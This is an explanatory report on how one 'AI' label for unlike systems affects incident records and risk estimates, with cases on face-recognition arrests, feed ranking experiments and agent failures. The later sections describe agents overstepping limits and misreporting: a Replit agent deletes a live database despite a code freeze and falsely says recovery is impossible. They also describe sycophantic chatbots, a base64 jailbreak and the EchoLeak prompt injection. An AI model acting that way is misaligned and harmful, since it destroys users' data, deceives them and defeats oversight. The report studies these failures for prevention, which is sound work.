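# One "AI" label for unlike systems: effects on incident learning and risk estimates

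## What does the word "AI" cover, and what is an AI incident?

The term "artificial intelligence" (AI) covers many kinds of computer system, including software that matches faces, ranks news stories, generates pictures, holds conversations or drives cars. When one of these systems plays a part in harming someone, researchers and regulators call the event an "AI incident", and several organizations record such events in public databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three of these databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) write that people want such records in order to prevent repeats of past harms, spot new risks, check whether safety measures work, and estimate risks for insurance policies. Whether using one label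 for such different systems helps or hinders that work is an open question.

### Two incidents from November 2024

On November 13, 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework about the difficulties facing aging adults. One reply described the student as "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* includes the full message. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) quotes Google's explanation that large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) sometimes give "non-sensical responses". The company promised to prevent similar outputs.

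Two days later the Turkish journalist Bahadır Özgür wrote on social media that changes to Google's algorithms had cut reader traffic to news sites by 60 to 80%. Editors at several independent outlets made similar complaints in Duvar English's *Google restrictions threaten independent media in Turkey, spark backlash*. The losses came through Google News and Discover, two services that choose which stories to show readers. The figure comes from the outlets' side, and Duvar English is the English edition of one of them. The International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom organization, gave the same range in its *Letter to Google urging action on algorithmic impact on independent media*, and asked Google for the raw traffic and ranking data that could show whether independent outlets had fared worse than pro-government ones. Google denies targeting anyone, and a spokesperson told Hayatsever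 and Erkoyun (2025), in *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes*, that the changes aim to improve search overall. By then one outlet, Gazete Duvar, had announced its closure, blaming the algorithm changes and inflation.

Allmendinger and colleagues set these two events side by side because Alphabet, Google's parent company, was behind both systems. A table of incidents per company counts them as two, but a safety engineer could learn very little from that total. To investigate the Gemini message, the engineer would start from a single conversation and look at what the student typed, what Gemini replied, and why no filter caught the reply. The ranking change may have produced no identifiable bad output, since each list of stories might look ordinary on its own and the harm shows up only in a comparison of traffic before and after the change. Neither a better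 filter for abusive text nor the reversal of a ranking update would help both the student and the Turkish newsrooms.

The total is useful for some questions. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about a given kind of harm before it occurred, so it made sense to put everything Alphabet was involved in on one list. Alphabet's filings had covered the kind of risk in the Gemini case but not the kind in the Turkish one. Problems arise when people use the same list to work out what went wrong or how likely it is to happen again.

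### Types of AI system

One way to sort AI systems is by what they do in use. The table gives six types.

| System type | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Assigns a label or score to a case | Bank software that scores a loan applicant |
| Recommender system | Selects and orders items for people | A social media feed |
| Generative system | Produces text, images, audio or video on request | An image generator that draws a cow in a sweater |
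| Chatbot | Holds a conversation, with each reply depending on what came before | Gemini helping with homework |
| Language agent | Uses a language model to take actions through tools | An assistant that reads and sends email |
| Driving automation | Steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle | A robotaxi |

Some of these categories are more distinct than others. A chatbot is a generative system, and the same language model can run as a chatbot in one product and as an agent in another, depending on whether it can do anything besides reply. Driving automation, like a software agent, acts on its own, but it controls a physical vehicle and has a natural measure of use (miles driven) that software agents lack.

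The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed a standard form for reporting AI incidents that contains a similar list. The form, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), lists tasks that include recognition, recommenders, forecasting, chatbots and content generation. It also has a separate four-step scale for how far the system acts without a human. The task list has no separate entries for language agents or driving automation, so a reporter would have to describe them using some mix of tasks and a high autonomy level.

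The form sensibly lets a reporter tick several tasks, because one product can combine several types of system. Google's search service is a recommender system because it ranks web pages, and a generative system because it writes AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with the results. OECD's *Google AI Overviews decimate independent website traffic* (2025) records traffic losses of up to 70% at small and mid-sized websites. Publishers blame the summaries, but Google disputes that AI is the cause. OECD's *French Newspapers File Complaint Against Google Over AI-Generated Summaries* (2026) covers a similar complaint by a federation of nearly 300 newspapers. The harm in both records closely resembles the harm in Turkey, since publishers lose readers and then revenue, but the suspected cause is different. A summary can tell readers enough that they don't click through, while a ranking change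 can keep them from seeing the story at all. Neither the kind of harm nor the name of the product is enough to distinguish these causes.

The boundary of the term "AI" is also unclear. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This definition is deliberately broad enough to cover every row of the table. The AI Incident Database is a public archive maintained by human editors. Its page *Defining an “AI Incident”* acknowledges that no clear line separates AI from other algorithms, and leaves the decision about what counts as AI to a growing set of editorial rules. Legal definitions vary and are discussed later.

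### The vehicle analogy

The best-known complaint about the single label comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). In *AI Snake Oil*, they ask readers to imagine a world where people have only the word "vehicle" for bikes, trucks, buses and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are bad for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After news of a better rocket, customers ask car dealers about faster models. Fraud is common because buyers don't know what to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is roughly our situation with AI. They argue that ChatGPT and a bank's loan-scoring software differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

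The analogy is a good warning that evidence about one member of a broad class can be poor evidence about another, and that people who share a word may not notice they are discussing different things. It is less useful as an argument against the broad word itself. The English word "vehicle" causes little confusion because speakers also have "bike" and "truck", and a transport agency can count all vehicle deaths and then break the total down. The imaginary world lacks these narrower words, so the analogy supports adding system types to incident records but gives no reason to drop the "AI" heading.

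The thought experiment may also exaggerate how separate the types of AI are. A bike and a rocket share almost no parts, whereas a chatbot and a language agent may run on the same model, so a flaw found in one can matter for the other. Loan scoring and ChatGPT are easy to tell apart, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves group chatbots and image generators together as "generative AI". In a summary of the book, they name only two other kinds, predictive AI and the AI that social media companies use. A thought experiment can't settle how finely to divide the field, or establish that anyone who reads incident databases has actually confused one type of AI with another.

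The same summary raises a different problem, that the meaning of "AI" changes over time. People called spellcheck and robotic vacuum cleaners AI when they were new, but stopped once the products worked well. If databases follow ordinary usage, their counts of "AI incidents" may cover different systems from one decade to the next.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The word "incident" is no more settled than "AI". Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of it as of July 2025. The main disagreement is over whether it includes events that ended up harming nobody.

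The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is therefore an AI hazard.

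*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. It limits near harm to cases where something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the database counts the event as an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the database would usually leave the event out because the robot's own safeguard worked.

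Whether near misses count as incidents greatly affects the total. In an early round of labeling on the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Excluding near misses, as the OECD's definition requires, would reduce the count from 100 to between 41 and 85, depending on how many of the unclear cases were near misses, even though the systems would be no safer.

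Both definitions depend on whether AI was involved in the chain of causes. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors test this by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The Gemini message easily qualifies, because it would not exist without the chatbot. The Turkish case is harder, since an editor has to estimate how much traffic the outlets would have had under the old ranking. This difficulty is one reason the database records allegations without trying to settle every claim of fact.

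It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. IPI's letter attributes the Turkish losses to three separate updates, in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025, which affected several outlets. An editor could reasonably record one incident, three, or one per outlet. Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or ongoing episode once, so months of lost traffic across a country's independent press count the same as one harmful chatbot reply.

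### Exposure and harm rate

Even a perfect count would not tell anyone how risky a system is, because the count also depends on how much people use it. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, and the harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure:

harm rate = harmful events ÷ exposure

Aviation is the usual model. Airline fatalities have fallen 81-fold since 1970 when measured against passenger miles, according to the AI Incident Database. The division matters, since a raw count of deaths would mix up safer aircraft with changes in how much people fly. (Aviation also uses "incident" in nearly the opposite sense to the OECD. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, and one that burns the crew is an accident.)

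The right unit of exposure for AI depends on the type of system: miles for driving automation, conversations for chatbots, and decisions for classifiers. Google could in principle calculate a meaningful rate by dividing the number of threatening Gemini replies by the number of Gemini conversations. For the Turkish case, the denominator could be ranking updates, outlets ranked or stories shown, and each would give a very different rate. There is no obvious way to combine units such as miles and conversations, so it is unclear what a harm rate for "AI" as a whole would measure.

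### Three separate claims

The case against the single label contains three claims, which call for different evidence:

- Incident records merge system types.
- The merging hides how systems fail, or distorts estimates of risk.
- A different way of classifying incidents would do better.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a single collection that ranges from autonomous vehicle accidents to algorithmic discrimination, so its total, at least, combines different types of system. This could be harmless, because some questions don't depend on system type, and a reader who wants to know how a system failed can open the individual record, where the description may make the type obvious. To show damage, a critic has to identify a question that people can't answer, or would answer wrongly, using the merged records. A database might also support incident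 learning but not risk estimates, if it preserves a full account of every failure but gives a misleading total because nobody recorded exposure.

Even if the single "AI" label does harm incident learning and risk estimates, sorting incidents by system type might not fix the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues divided incidents by the kind of harm and found that company filings had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on the system) but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The kind of harm was very informative for their question, and they found the gap without using system types. Categories based on technology also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Any replacement has to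 stay usable as products change, and editors have to be able to apply it to events like the Turkish one, where the company that runs the system has the data and outsiders mostly do not.

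## How do classifiers and recommender systems fail?

Classifiers and recommender systems both turn data into scores, but they fail in very different ways. A face-matching program scores how alike two photos are. A bad match can put an innocent person in jail, and an investigator can trace how that happened. A social media feed scores how likely someone is to click on a post, and it may slightly shift the opinions of millions of people without any of them noticing.

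### Thresholds

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no. The people who run the system choose a threshold, and any score above it counts as a yes. This leads to two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong yes, such as matching a stranger to a suspect he resembles. A false negative is a wrong no, such as missing the culprit because the photo is too dark. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the best setting depends on which error does more harm. A phone maker can use a high threshold because an owner whose phone fails to recognize them can type a passcode instead. A police force with no other leads may prefer a low one.

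Some police searches have no effective threshold. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on investigative searches, it sets the threshold to zero, so the software returns the most similar faces it can find, however weak the resemblance.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents several people whom police arrested after false matches. In sworn testimony from one of these cases, published by the ACLU (2024), a Michigan State Police official said that a search generally returned 536 photos, with 243 from each of two algorithms and 50 from an FBI system. An examiner then compared eyes, ears, hairlines and other features to choose one "viable candidate" as a lead, and at least one colleague or supervisor reviewed the choice.

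### Base rates

Suppose police search a gallery of 1,000,000 photos with software that wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. That error rate sounds tiny, but the search involves a million comparisons:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false candidates on average

Suppose also that the gallery contains the culprit, and that the software finds the right photo 95% of the time. The average search then returns 0.95 right candidates and 10 wrong ones, so a candidate picked at random is right about 9% of the time:

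0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10) ≈ 0.09

This happens because the base rate, the share of examined cases that are true matches, is very low. Only one photo in the million shows the culprit, so even very rare errors outnumber the one correct match. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Wrong candidates | Right candidates | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
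| None | 10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| The gallery has only a 50% chance of containing the culprit | 10 | 0.475 | 5% |
| The gallery grows to 5,000,000 photos | 50 | 0.95 | 2% |
| A stricter threshold cuts false matches to 1 in 10,000,000 and correct finds to 80% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |

The stricter threshold makes each candidate match far more reliable, but one search in five now misses a culprit whose photo is in the gallery. If the culprit's photo isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong at any threshold.

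Real galleries can be larger than the one in the example. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. According to a court brief by the ACLU (2024), the face search in her case returned 73 candidates from a database of more than five million arrest photos.

The 9% figure is not the chance that a real police lead is correct, because a trained examiner should do better than a random pick, and candidates near the top of the list are more likely to be correct than those near the bottom. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to all software. It follows NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which models a search as many one-to-one comparisons. Most algorithms work that way, but a significant minority don't, and some keep the rate of false positives steady as the gallery grows. Only trial searches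 can measure the error rate for those.

### Unequal errors and drift

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. If the software in the example wrongly matched members of one group once in 10,000 comparisons, a search for someone from that group would return about 100 wrong candidates instead of 10, and only 1% of candidates would be right. False matches are also often more common between people of the same sex, age and ancestry, so a group that is overrepresented in a gallery of arrest photos can face more of them.

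In 2019 tests on a database of 1.6 million US mugshots, NIST found higher rates of false positives for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms whose error rates differed least between groups were also among the most accurate. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the differences in the best algorithms were "undetectable". Bias can therefore vary between face recognition products, so an investigator needs to know which algorithm and version the police used.

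Test results also apply only to cases like those in the test. Drift is the difference between the data a classifier receives in use and the data its makers trained and tested it on. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate at comparing a carefully posed photo with a visa photo, but none reached that level when comparing an unposed photo with one from a kiosk. A still from a ceiling camera is more like an unposed photo than a posed one.

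Face recognition can also fail because the photos or software are old. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition search matched a blurry still of a watch thief to the photo from his expired driver's license. His newer license photo did not come up as a likely match, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit. Slides by NIST's Grother show that one vendor's algorithms improved greatly between 2017 and 2026, and list using old algorithms as a risk. An error rate from 2019 may therefore be much too high for a police force with new software but about right for one that never upgraded.

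Some classifiers are unreliable even without drift. In *How to spot real value in AI*, Murray reports a talk in which Narayanan described hiring software that rated job candidates from 30-second videos. Adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a pair of glasses changed the scores greatly. Better cameras or newer data would not fix such software, because there is little reason to think its scores ever measured suitability for the job.

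### From a face search to an arrest

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, at his home in Fort Myers. Police accused him of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Dillon said he had never been to the city, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from his lawsuit against the police, gives his side of the events in detail. The police dispute parts of it.

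| Date | What happened | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2023 | Took phone photos of a screen showing the restaurant's surveillance footage | Police officer |
| By December 15 | Compared the suspect's face with a photo database and scored the resemblance | Software |
| December 15 | Reported a "93% match" to Dillon | Sheriff's sergeant |
| December 15 | Phoned Dillon, who denied everything and mentioned a scar from his hairline to his nose | Investigator |
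| January 10, 2024 | Showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's | Police officer |
| January 12 | Searched license plate records and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county at the time | Crime analyst |
| July 31 | Requested a warrant without mentioning the phone call or the plate search | Investigator |
| August 1 | Signed the warrant | Judge |

The software did one of these eight steps, and it may not have malfunctioned, since Dillon could look like the man in the footage. A similarity score of 93% measures how close two faces are on the software's own scale, not a 93% chance that they belong to the same person. As the worked example shows, a search can return ten very similar faces that all belong to the wrong people. According to the ACLU, the sergeant didn't tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored,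 and the investigator didn't ask.

The lineup did not independently confirm the match, because the software had picked Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect. Police normally choose the other photos in a lineup to resemble the candidate, so those people tend to look less like the real culprit than the candidate does. A witness who honestly picks the closest face will then often pick the person the software wrongly matched. According to the ACLU, in more than half of the 15 known US wrongful arrests that followed false matches, police showed a lineup to a witness who chose the wrong person. The true number of such arrests could be higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

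The police say they had more than a face match. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, they said two witnesses picked Dillon's photo, but the complaint describes only one. A second witness would have had the same problem as the first if the lineup was built around the same false match. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would throw out any officer who offered a face match alone as grounds for an arrest. Written policy in Jacksonville Beach also treated matches as leads only.

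Without the search, Dillon would almost certainly never have become a suspect, so the case easily counts as an AI incident. But many of the ways to prevent it were up to the police. They could have exported the original video instead of photographing a screen, or asked McDonald's for its mobile order records. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which should have raised doubts about a man who lived several hours away. Detroit's settlement with Williams also restricts police conduct, barring arrests based only on a face match or on a lineup that directly follows one, according to the ACLU of Michigan.

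Courts have treated these cases differently. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. That officer had a lineup identification as well as a match. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit proceed against a detective whom the plaintiff accuses of relying on a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". If the lineup explains the different rulings, courts may be giving weight to the step that a false match is most likely to spoil.

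More accurate software would probably prevent some of these arrests, but accurate software can also cause harm. Narayanan argues that mass surveillance with face recognition is dangerous partly because the technology now works so well. An incident record that covers only errors would omit that kind of harm.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

A recommender system chooses from far more items than anyone could read. On a typical social media platform, it predicts how likely a user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each post, combines the predictions into one score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

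Suppose a platform gives a like 1 point and a comment 10. A recipe has a 20% chance of a like from a certain user and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insult aimed at a political party has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65. The platform ranks the insult first, even though the user is four times as likely to like the recipe.

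Every prediction in this example could be correct. The problem is the goal, since people often engage with things they don't enjoy or would rather not see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which sensational, moralizing or hostile posts drew more engagement. It also describes a study by Milli and colleagues, who found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when viewing the political tweets the algorithm recommended.

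Ranking also affects the data that later rankings depend on. Users can only click on what they see, and their clicks shape what the system shows them next. People who write posts notice what gets attention and produce more of it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests this kind of feedback loop in two controlled experiments. In the second, personalizing a ranking and rewarding engagement together made audiences more polarized and led them to more extreme material. Controlled experiments can isolate the loop, but they can't show how strong the effect is on a real platform, where people also see a lot of unrelated content.

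### Field experiments on feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best tests on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned US users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. The experiment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it.

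Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ from one another). It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It had no detectable effect on party identification or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

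Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in views. This half of the experiment had about three times as many participants, so a lack of data is an unlikely explanation. Gauthier and colleagues think the feedback loop is partly responsible. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. This is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than for the main result because it comes from the roughly half of participants whose followed accounts the researchers could check. The main result is also limited to people who had been using the chronological feed, who made up only 24% of participants.

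Nobody reports this kind of effect as an incident, partly because nobody can tell whose views changed as a result of it. About 33% of the people who stayed on the chronological feed expressed negative sentiment about the Ukrainian president, compared with about 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. For every 1,000 people who switch, roughly 75 more hold that view, but about 330 would have held it anyway, and even the people themselves can't tell which group they are in. It is also debatable whether the change is a harm, since people whose politics have shifted may be happy with their new opinions. The Turkish news outlets, by contrast, could at least point to a date and a fall in traffic.

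Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widespread harms. Recommender systems are an especially clear example of this underreporting, so a database with few incidents involving feeds provides almost no evidence about whether feeds are safe.

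Stray and colleagues tested whether ranking social media posts differently could reduce polarization. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that appeal to both sides of politics, and another added articles from reliable news sources.

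Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, equal to about two and a half years of its average growth over the past few decades (0.6 points a year). Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. Users reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

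The result is encouraging but fragile. Only three of the ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues chose in advance changed significantly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones received a weaker treatment. Only two of the five alternatives significantly reduced polarization on their own, so the average partly hides which kinds of change work. The experiment also can't show that the usual ranking had made people more polarized, because every group used a feed.

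Other experiments had mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues, as summarized by Stray and colleagues, moved polarizing posts lower in people's X feeds for ten days and reduced the gap by 2.1 points. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, removed reshared posts, or showed less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarization.

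These findings are compatible. A chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts, so switching to one is a weaker treatment than moving the hostile posts down. And if an algorithm has lasting effects, as the X experiment suggests, researchers can't measure those effects by turning it off for a few weeks. Feed ranking probably affects political attitudes, but the effects are small and depend on the platform and on what changes in the feed. The evidence doesn't support the popular claim that algorithms are the main cause of political polarization.

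### What an investigator would need

In both types of system, a score leads to a decision, and people tend to trust the score too much. The investigator in Florida treated a similarity score as a near-certain identification. Users of a feed rarely see a score, but most accept the order it produces. In the X experiment, 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The two types also overlap. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested used classifiers to decide which posts were toxic or appealed to both parties, so any mistakes by those classifiers affected the feed.

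Investigating a classifier failure requires quite different evidence from investigating a recommender failure. A face match is either right or wrong, so an investigator can check a single case. Checking Dillon's case would require the original image, the name and version of the algorithm, the size of the gallery and the full list of candidates with their scores. Error rates for people of Dillon's age, sex and race would then show whether the mistake was rare or one that police should expect regularly.

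A feed has no correct order to check against, so an investigator has to compare large groups of people who saw different rankings. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 17,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues managed with fewer, partly because they surveyed the same people before and after the rankings changed. Platforms can run such comparisons easily, while outsiders have to recruit volunteers and build browser extensions.

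Detecting some classifier failures also takes population-level evidence. If a bank's software wrongly rejects slightly more applicants from one group, each rejected applicant receives an ordinary refusal and has no reason to suspect the software. Someone has to compare error rates across thousands of decisions to find the pattern. Dillon, by contrast, knew something had gone wrong as soon as the deputy arrived at his door.

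## How do generative systems and language agents fail?

In Robert Dillon's case, software produced a score and people carried out the other steps. Generative systems and language agents can carry out more of the steps that lead to harm. The harm usually follows one of three patterns, each of which calls for a different investigation: a person misuses a generator that works as designed, a chatbot's words harm its user, or an agent takes a harmful action.

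### Misuse

Suppose a criminal finds a recording of a company director, copies the voice with a speech generator, and phones the accounts department to ask for an urgent transfer. A clerk recognizes the voice and sends the money. This is deepfake fraud, which uses synthetic media to imitate a real person. The generator copied the voice as designed, and a more accurate copy would have made the fraud easier.

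The failure lies mostly outside the model, in a payment process that accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity. If staff had to call back on a known number, the fraud would fail whether the voice came from software or from a good impressionist. An investigator would want phone records, bank records and the generator supplier's customer records, but the generator's error rate would not help. In a database with many deepfakes, a large share of the incidents are therefore crimes rather than malfunctions.

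Some of these thefts may not qualify as AI incidents, because fraudsters impersonated executives by phone and email long before voice cloning, and these thefts could have succeeded without it.

Misuse and malfunction can occur together, because many generators have safeguards meant to block harmful requests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes models that refused malicious requests in plain English but complied when the user wrote them in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The user is responsible for the request, but an incident recorded only as "misuse" omits the gap in the safeguards, which the developer can fix.

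### Conversations that harm the user

The problem with the threatening Gemini message is obvious from that single reply. Other chatbot harms build up over many messages that may each look harmless. *DelusionEval* (2026) cites clinical research that links sustained chatbot use to psychiatric harm and suggests feedback loops as one mechanism. In such a loop, a user proposes an odd idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with a bolder version.

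*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. The chatbots were highly sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too readily. Many users came to believe that the chatbot was conscious or that they had unlocked superintelligent abilities in it. Every participant's chatbot used certain conversational tactics, and conversations with these tactics were about twice as long as those without.

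The tactics may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives any tactic more chances to appear. The study included only people who had reported harm, so it can't show how often similar conversations do no harm. Talk of suicide or self-harm isn't a reliable sign of failure either, because discussing such thoughts can help patients.

A harmful conversation may result from training that took place long before it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected that several changes, including greater use of user feedback, had each looked beneficial but together made the model too flattering. Users may give good ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to flatter.

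A user harmed by such a model has only their own chat history, which can't show that a training change affected everyone. An investigator would need the whole conversation and the developer's record of recent changes to the model.

### How an agent turns text into damage

A language agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and writes a command, such as a web search or a file deletion. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next command. The scaffolding runs these commands with the agent's passwords and permissions.

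An agent therefore usually takes a harmful action only when the model writes a bad command, a tool can carry it out, and the agent's credentials give access to something valuable. Many attacks also need the agent to read untrusted content, such as an email or web page from a stranger. Language models take in instructions and information as one stream of text and can confuse the two. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in the content, a technique called prompt injection.

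EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined all of these. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot could read the user's inbox and confidential files, so if it followed the instructions, it could send private data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. A filter for malicious emails, narrower access to files, or a block on sending data to strangers could each have stopped the attack, even if the model followed the hidden instructions.

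### The Replit database deletion

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody attacks them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the live system. The AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 1152.

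SaaStr, the harmed company, published an account of how the model's behavior combined with the platform's design to cause the damage. The agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Replit used a single database for testing and for live data, which SaaStr hadn't realized, so the commands wiped real records. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, including in eleven warnings in capital letters, but these instructions were only text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software could enforce them.

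The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation.

Different fixes would have prevented different parts of this incident. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. A technical lock would have enforced the freeze whatever the model wrote. Better documentation might have prevented the false advice about recovery, but the deletion would still have happened. A model that reliably followed instructions would not have deleted the data, but it is hard to verify that a model will follow them every time.

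Replit's changes were mostly to the platform. It separated the databases, improved its recovery tools and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses another one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

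The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which news reports repeated, is weak evidence of what went wrong. A model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the cause, and this agent had already given false information about recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements.

Nine months later, a coding agent deleted the live database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane, who was using the agent, blames the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase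 live data and backups without confirmation, and the agent's access tokens worked across environments.

Replit's main fix might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which already had a separate testing environment. The more general lesson from both cases is that an agent's credentials shouldn't give it access to live data, and that a deletion should require approval the agent can't supply. Readers couldn't learn this from an incident record that contained only the words "AI deleted database".

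Other deletions had different causes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She believes it lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized their conversation. Storing approvals outside the conversation might have prevented this. In another case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the location of a folder wrong and erased the user's home directory. Checking the folder's location might have prevented that deletion.

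Agents often give no sign that anything has gone wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as normal in 68% and recognized the harm and apologized in 21%. Among reports that covered recovery, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data. The share may be lower among all agent accidents, because people who get everything back have less reason to report the problem.

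### The Agent Incident Registry

General incident databases rarely record an agent's permissions or what triggered its actions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill this gap. A search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates reduced these to 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

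The registry assigns every record a causal role, which describes the part the AI system played.

| Causal role | Meaning | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
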